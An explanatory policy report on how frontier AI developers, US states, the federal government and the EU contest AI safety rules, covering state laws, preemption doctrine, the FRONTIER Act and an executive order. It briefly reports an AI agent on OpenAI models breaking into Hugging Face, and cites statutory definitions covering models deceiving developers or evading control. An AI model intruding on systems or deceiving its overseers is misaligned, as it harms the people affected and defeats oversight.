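# Disputes between AI regulators and frontier developers, and how they are resolved

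## Who is in dispute, over what, and how to judge a resolution

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that set a safety baseline, a minimum set of duties that every covered developer must meet. The developers, the states, the US federal government and the European Commission disagree about how much a baseline should demand and who has the right to set it. As of early December 2026 the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, and the federal government is pressing the states that have passed their own laws to stop regulating it.

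### The parties and their powers

Congress has the most power in the American dispute because it can pass a statute that displaces state law (preemption), but it has not yet done so for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and seem eager to use their majorities, though what they will do about AI is unclear. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December debate between a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and the head of a privacy group, none of whom predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

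The president and the agencies under him can move faster but have less authority. They can sue states, attach conditions to federal money and publish their own reading of existing law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests new models, but only under voluntary agreements with developers.

A state can regulate developers whose models reach its residents, and because developers release the same model nationwide, one state's rule tends to govern their conduct everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois, whose laws are now largely aligned, have set a de facto national compliance standard. In each state, the attorney general sues over violations and an agency receives the developers' reports. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, when he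 signed the Illinois law, said Congress and the president should be passing something similar but had been unwilling.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate these providers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

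Developers have no public authority, but they have the models, the test results and many of the engineers who can interpret them. A regulator therefore often has to learn from a company what it should require of that company. Developers can also sue a state, refuse to sign a voluntary code, or draft a bill themselves.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some disputes are between levels of government, over who may regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The legal question in such a challenge is often whether the state has the power to make the rule, so a court can strike down even a sensible one. States also limit what their own cities may regulate.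 California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reserves the whole subject to the state.

In other disputes, a company and a regulator disagree over what the rules require. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department also sued. Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled, so the legal question stayed open. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

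Countries also quarrel over companies based in one country with customers in another. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. The case concerned competition, not AI safety, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act against Google.

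Distinguishing these conflicts is useful because different bodies can resolve them. Congress or a court can decide who may regulate. A company and a regulator can negotiate a standard, or ask a judge what the existing one means. Governments that disagree over a company mostly resort to diplomacy and trade pressure. Even if a federal statute settled every dispute between the federal government and California, OpenAI or Meta could still contest the statute's content, and it would not bind EU regulators.

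### What the main laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The laws place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that would meet the same revenue threshold in a federal draft.

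All three states also define catastrophic risk alike, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

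The likeness is partly deliberate, because New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to adopt California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The table is based on the two statutes already named, the amended New York text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Articles 51, 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act.

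| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (also over $500 million revenue) | All: transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
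| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement with the state | In force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit | In force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, GPAI duties | Providers of GPAI models on the EU market; more duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations); no revenue threshold | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

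Governor Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to the official notice in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, only one of the three state laws is in effect.

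The laws differ mostly in strictness. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's article has no whistleblower section. The EU's rules differ more from the American ones. Their compute threshold is ten times lower, a company with no revenue can exceed it, and exceeding it creates a presumption that the provider may contest.

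All three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It must involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The intrusion killed and injured nobody, so it seems to fall outside the reporting duty unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrably raised catastrophic risk.

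### What the developers want

OpenAI asked for more regulation in 2026. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that builds on the state laws and makes CAISI the main federal safety institution. In July, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, explained how to get there in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Under what he calls reverse federalism, states pass laws that mirror one another, the matching laws become a de facto national standard, and Congress later adopts it. He warned against a patchwork of state laws and wanted federal experts to handle highly technical reviews.

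By 9 September the tone was more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capability and asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support. He wrote that the federal rules should bind only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, but left open whether the rules should bar states from going further.

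Anthropic's position on that question has changed. In June it told Congress not to block state laws without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October the press published a draft bill that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators, and would override some state laws on the same subjects. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

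Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text translated published ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answered that people read a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. That seems right, since an opening offer tends to influence the negotiation that follows. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised a revision.

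On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stricter proposal. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would require tests by public agencies or licensed third parties, allow training as well as release to be blocked under set conditions, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve later ones. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

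Google, Meta and xAI reveal their positions more through what they have signed and whom they have sued. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for GPAI providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in full. Meta refused; Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, which Soares calls X, accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That choice and its suit over Colorado's law suggest that xAI is more willing to accept duties on catastrophic risk than other kinds of AI rules. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that all five developers had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. The accord has no legal force, and because all five signed it, their signatures don't show how their positions differ.

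One reason a large company might prefer uniform rules to none is that having no rules is rarely an option. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. A single national rule, even a fairly demanding one, saves money compared with following many different state laws.

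The rule may also require little change from its supporters. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on OpenAI's list. Critics often add that such rules burden small rivals. This objection is weaker against the state laws in the table because their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, though a newcomer just above that threshold would find them more burdensome than Google does.

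Another, more public-spirited reason, which may be sincere, is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. Amodei argues that a single company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days before it uses a new model in research on later ones. That is far less than Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect this gap from a company that thinks a precaution is worthwhile but will not accept the full disadvantage of taking it while competitors are free to skip it.

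### Four tests of a resolution

A settlement can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it makes sense to put several separate questions to any mechanism.

One test of a resolution is whether it changes what developers do. Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of change because, according to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice before any law required them. Better evidence would be a release that a company delayed or a safeguard it added because of the rule, but the cause can be hard to establish. For example, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, apparently without an order from any regulator.

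A good resolution gives developers one workable rule, even if the laws behind it differ. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in New York and Illinois and reports earlier than California requires, so it can use one procedure in all three states. Contradictory requirements are the real problem. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, according to Keith. California's SB 53 also provides a way to avoid duplication. The state may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that meets the federal rule then meets California's.

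A resolution should also be judged by whether it takes effect in time. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the same panel, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI." Delay can come from court and legislative schedules or from the law itself. Illinois passed its framework and audit duties in 2026 but will not apply them until 2028, when developers will probably have replaced the models its legislators had in mind.

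A good resolution resists industry control. Companies will help write almost any technical rule because they know the technology best, so their participation doesn't prove control. A resolution passes this test if it departs from the companies' wishes where the public interest requires it, and if someone they neither choose nor pay can check their claims. This test often conflicts with the demand for speed and uniformity. A bill drafted by the largest developers may pass quickly and apply everywhere, because the opponents best able to delay it have already agreed to its terms.

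## How a federal statute overrides state AI laws

Congress can end a dispute between a state and a developer by passing a valid statute that preempts the state's law, without deciding who is right about safety. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law supreme and binds state judges to it. A preempted state law stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it. How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on its wording and, where that is unclear, on how a court reads it.

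### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when the statute contains a clause that names the state laws it displaces. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, and he sued the manufacturer under New York law. The federal statute on medical devices barred states from imposing any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that liability under state law would be such a requirement because federal regulators had approved the device, so Riegel lost. In 2016 the Court said that judges should read an express clause by its plain wording, without a presumption in the states' favor.

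Even without such a clause, a court can find that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room (field preemption). Arizona made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to carry registration papers that federal law already required. The Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), even though it copied the federal one, because Congress had taken over the whole field of alien registration. A developer would struggle to make this argument about frontier AI today, since Congress has passed no statute on it.

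Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Courts rarely find that obeying both is impossible. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules let Florida growers judge an avocado's maturity by its picking date, weight and size, while California refused to admit avocados with less than 8% oil. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules did not displace California's, because growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it passed both tests.

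It is harder to predict when a court will find that a state law obstructs a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier sued under local law after a crash in her 1987 Honda, which had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint and phase them in. The Court ruled against her by 5 to 4 because a legal duty to install airbags would have defeated the choice the regulators meant to leave open. A frontier developer could one day argue similarly that a state AI law upsets a careful balance Congress struck between safety and speed.

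### The choices in a preemption clause

Congress's most important choice is whether to set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor because it displaces any lower state minimum but lets states set a higher one. The medical device clause in *Riegel* works as a ceiling because it forbids states to add to the federal requirements. A demanding federal ceiling can protect people better than a floor too low to change anything, provided that Congress keeps raising the ceiling as the technology changes.

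Congress can also add a savings clause listing state laws it wants to keep, but those laws can still be preempted if they conflict with the federal statute. In *Geier*, the car safety statute's savings clause preserved common-law liability, but the Court held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied. State lawyers therefore have to check a proposed law against the whole federal statute, including the parts that don't mention the states.

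If a federal statute preempts state AI laws permanently, states can regain their power only by getting Congress to repeal the preemption. A sunset clause ends preemption after a set period, such as three years, unless the companies that want to keep it persuade Congress to renew it.

Congress can distinguish developing a model from using it. Because developers release one model nationwide, a state rule on training affects people who never elected that state's legislature. A rule on how Ohio hospitals use the model mostly affects Ohio. But a state can regulate development by regulating use. If Ohio barred its hospitals from using any model that no outside expert had tested, the rule would bind only hospitals, but developers would have to arrange the tests or lose those customers. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in 1983. It let California halt new nuclear plants, even though the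 federal government controlled nuclear safety, because California had acted for economic reasons.

### The attempts in Congress

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions, without creating any federal safety duties in their place. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill.

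That November, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December for lack of support. Days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. On 20 March 2026, the White House presented Congress with a legislative framework that, according to Broadband Breakfast, sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

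On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that policy on AI "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties." Unlike the moratorium, the draft proposed federal duties in exchange for preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

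The trade-off was a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state laws about how developers build models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the ban covered what a developer does before deployment and let states keep their rules on use and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office said the ban would apply to two California laws that have little to do with catastrophe: AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content.

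Critics objected mainly to that breadth. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states sent a letter opposing the freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its preemption.

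The 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as a single bill, so its authors split it up. They introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

The preemption clause, Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states and cities to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and the reporting of safety incidents to governments. This is much narrower than the June draft. It doesn't cover ordinary summaries of training data, watermarks, or whistleblower protection, so California and Illinois could probably keep those parts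 of their laws.

The bill does not define "new", and the clause's effect depends on that word. The clause might block only obligations that states create after Congress passes the act. In that case the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive, because governors have already signed them. Or it might block any obligation that the federal act does not already impose. Illinois could then enforce an audit duty that matched the federal one, but not a stricter one.

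The sponsors seem to have intended neither of these mild results. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets closely related state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause also bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it is meant to cover existing laws. But courts apply the statute, not the sponsors' summary, and some judges give summaries little weight. A state and a developer could each go to court with a plausible reading, even though the clause is supposed to bring certainty. Congress could prevent this by adding a one-sentence definition.

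Section 9(b) also protects companies from state AI laws when the rest of the act places few or no duties on them. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor apply only to companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. But the preemption clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a small company had a specialized biology model that could help someone design a pathogen, a state could not make the company disclose how it manages that risk, and the federal act would not require it to either.

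The bill sets no later start date for Section 9, so preemption would begin on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California already requires such frameworks. If Section 9(b) displaces California's requirement, developers could go up to a year without any American law requiring one.

The July text drops the June draft's three-year sunset on preemption, so preemption would last until Congress changed it. The ban on state laws would, however, be narrower than in the June draft. The three-year freeze that Doug Fiefia attacked at the December panel, which Keith places in the FRONTIER Act, was in the June draft.

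The savings clause, Section 9(c), keeps four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on the state's own purchases and use of AI. Rules for businesses and people who use AI survive only if they impose no substantive obligation on developers about how to build, test or release a model. That condition would help a developer challenge the imaginary Ohio hospital rule.

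States would lose much of their power to write AI rules but would help enforce the federal ones. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold.

Section 9(b) doesn't clearly cover a state law that simply bans the release of models above some level of danger, because such a law wouldn't be about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. A developer would probably argue that the ban obstructs Section 8, which gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This conflict preemption argument would closely resemble the one in *Geier*, and its outcome is uncertain.

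### Turning the clause into a floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill. Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later, but she had not published it by 29 November. The rewritten bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and displace weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI does most of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). Lau and colleagues take these details from a report in Politico.

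Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and the answer is often unclear. For example, neither the July bill nor the Illinois law is stricter for every company. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years is large enough for an audit under the Illinois law but not under the bill. A company that has spent $1.5 billion and earned $60 million over the same period needs an audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

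The laws also define incidents differently. The federal bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), even if nobody is harmed. The state definitions are narrower and mostly exclude such events when there is no harm. The intrusion into Hugging Face could well have counted under the federal bill. A court that compared the laws provision by provision might keep the Illinois audit requirement but displace the state's incident rule. A court that compared them as a whole would have to weigh the audit requirement against the incident rule. The outline, as reported, does not settle which method to use.

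One model is the Clean Air Act, which bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. However, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California a waiver if the state reasonably finds that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only on limited grounds, such as California having no compelling need for separate standards. Other states may then adopt California's standards but may not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and an agency compares them rather than a series of courts.

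The arrangement has also made California's power depend on who governs in Washington. The EPA withdrew a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several others, and California challenged the revocations in court. A similar rule for AI could designate one state's law as the permitted alternative. This would limit the variation among state laws that developers complain about, but states would have to trust a federal agency that might be hostile to them.

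### One audit duty under five federal rules

The Illinois audit requirement illustrates these differences for a developer large enough to fall under both the Illinois law and the federal one. Starting in 2028, Illinois requires such a developer to have an independent audit every year. The floor and ceiling examples assume that Congress requires an audit only every two years.

| Federal law | Duty that binds the developer | Reason |
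|---|---|---|
| None | Illinois's yearly audit | No federal law displaces it |
| Floor: audit every two years | Illinois's yearly audit and the federal one | Illinois is stricter, so its rule stands; one audit can satisfy both in the years when they coincide |
| Ceiling: audit every two years | The federal audit only | Illinois may not require more than Congress does |
| Section 9(b) as introduced | The bill's own yearly audit; Illinois's as well only if "new" spares it | The sponsors intend to displace the Illinois law, but the wording leaves room for doubt |
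| Preemption that has expired | Illinois's yearly audit again, plus any federal audit still in force | The state law was unenforceable but remained on the books |

Section 9(b) would barely change how often the developer is audited, because Section 4(c) of the bill also requires an audit every year. But if an audit missed a serious danger, the Illinois legislature could no longer require deeper checks or two audits a year. It would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act.

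The sunset matters because state laws still on the books can be enforced once the federal ban expires. If Congress had enacted a three-year ban in January 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit duty until January 2030, two years after the duty was due to begin. The duty would then have bound developers without a new vote in Illinois, unless the legislature had repealed it in the meantime.

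### Does the patchwork cost what industry says it does?

The usual argument for a federal ceiling is that developers can't comply with fifty different laws, but whether that is true depends on how the laws differ. Some duties are nested, so a developer that meets the strictest version also meets the others. If California's version of a rule costs $2 million to meet, New York's $3 million and Illinois's $5 million, a developer under nested rules pays $5 million rather than $10 million, and another state's weaker version would add no cost. But if two states' laws contradict each other, no amount of spending lets one model satisfy both. The developer has to sell different versions in the two states or stop selling in one of them.

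A developer can mostly comply with SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 by meeting the strictest version of each requirement. The thresholds match, meeting the shortest incident deadline satisfies all three, and a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California. The developer still has to file with several agencies and pay for an audit that only Illinois requires, so some costs add up. But sending similar documents to three offices is a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and none of the main duties forbids what another state demands. Developers are in roughly the same position as the avocado growers, who lost their case.

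Utah's failed bill, HB 286, fits the pattern. It used the same compute threshold and would have set a 15-day deadline for incident reports. It would also have required a child protection plan for large chatbots, which would have added work without contradicting the other three laws.

The patchwork could still get worse, because three attorneys general may interpret similar wording differently and a fourth state may use its own definitions. Schruers is right to worry about definitions, but turning the FRONTIER Act into a floor would add its own revenue and spending thresholds without removing the stricter state definitions. When laws are nested, floor preemption barely reduces compliance costs, because it removes only the state rules that a developer already satisfies by meeting the federal standard.

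Schruers's best example of a real contradiction is the clash between age verification and limits on collecting personal data. That example comes from online safety law, not frontier safety law. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of that clash in place because Section 9(c) keeps state protections for minors, so fixing it would take a different bill.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that roughly $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate is not independent and depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

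About 94% of the claimed saving depends on the argument that state laws slow AI adoption, faster adoption raises productivity, and higher productivity raises tax revenue. That portion does not measure what companies spend on compliance. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt only a few duties on catastrophic risk. Requiring a few developers to report accidents is unlikely to slow AI adoption by dentists and insurers much, and might even speed it up if buyers trusted the models more as a result. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for a broad moratorium and has almost no bearing on Section 9(b).

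States answer that variety is useful. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" that try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports him, since the bill includes California's frameworks, New York's 72-hour incident deadline and Illinois's yearly audit. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had far fewer state rules to copy.

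In Keith's account of the panel, the industry's reply is that inconsistent duties fall hardest on small businesses, and that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult. This is unconvincing for frontier safety, given the states' revenue threshold. A better objection is that states can invent rules for frontier AI but are poorly placed to test them against each other, because the effects of a rule don't stay inside one state. When Illinois orders an audit, the result affects people in all fifty states, for better or worse, so nobody can compare audited models in Illinois with unaudited ones in Indiana.

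Fiefia accepts part of this. He wants states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in much the same way, though the core of his own HB 286 would fall on the federal side.

EPIC's Alan Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption handle direct contradictions. Conflict preemption resolves contradictions between state and federal rules, but not between two states' rules on a point Congress has left open. Congress would have to add its own rule there, which is easy to do later without reopening everything else if the federal statute is a floor that sets only minimum standards.

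### The bill after the midterms

The midterm elections moved the debate towards a federal floor, a set of minimum standards that states may exceed. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ted Lieu of California, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. He is drafting his own bill, which would set a floor for testing, auditing and disclosure.

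H.R. 9925 will expire when the new Congress begins in January unless this Congress passes it first. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the AI bills for a floor vote in December. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. If the bill expires, she would have to introduce it again.

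Democrats also lack the votes to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than they will have. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some skeptical Republicans might help, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. A floor would also protect the strict state laws that his administration has been trying to remove. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

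If the two sides fail to agree, the state laws stay in force. That gives Democrats more leverage on preemption, because California, New York and Illinois keep their rules and other states can add stricter ones. Developers who want one national rulebook have more reason to compromise, and might accept tougher duties in return for a ceiling on state rules. But delay also hurts supporters of strong rules, since only Congress can create a national power to suspend a dangerous model, and the state laws contain no similar power.

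## Executive pressure on states without a new statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined that year to block state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. It doesn't repeal those laws or impose duties on developers.

Trump gave his reasons for acting before Congress in the order itself (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. He also wrote that the United States is racing its adversaries for the lead in AI, and that his administration must check the most onerous state laws until Congress sets a national standard.

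The strongest argument for executive pressure without a new statute is that a state law may already violate the Constitution or a federal statute, and companies shouldn't have to obey it for years while Congress debates. But this argument justifies acting only against laws that are already invalid. A state law that is merely expensive or unwise remains binding until Congress preempts it.

### Why the president needs Congress or an agency

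The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but not a presidential instruction. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States owed them this review. Texas refused to reopen José Medellín's case, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the president could not, on his own authority, turn an international obligation into law that bound the states.

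An agency's regulation can displace state law, as the airbag rule did in *Geier*, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, it also barred states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the FCC had just disclaimed the authority over broadband that it needed to impose the ban.

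An agency's opinion that federal law preempts state law has less force than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's opinion, stated in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug's label barred state-law claims over inadequate warnings. Diana Levine, who lost her right hand and forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, kept the damages she had won under Vermont law because the label's warning was inadequate.

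### The order's instructions

| Instruction | Deadline | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general: form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department's power to sue |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | An advisory role in communications policy; the list itself has no legal force |
| Commerce: bar states on the list from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Control of a grant program that Congress created in 2021 |
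| All agencies: consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None | Whatever discretion each grant statute allows |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
| FCC: consider a national reporting standard for AI models that preempts state ones | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | The Communications Act |

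The first step was the task force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi set up on 9 January. By March it had filed no suits, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department to pick targets, according to Mondaq's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The Justice Department later went to court over Colorado's AI Act, the only such suit that Broadband Breakfast mentioned in its late-November review of the year.

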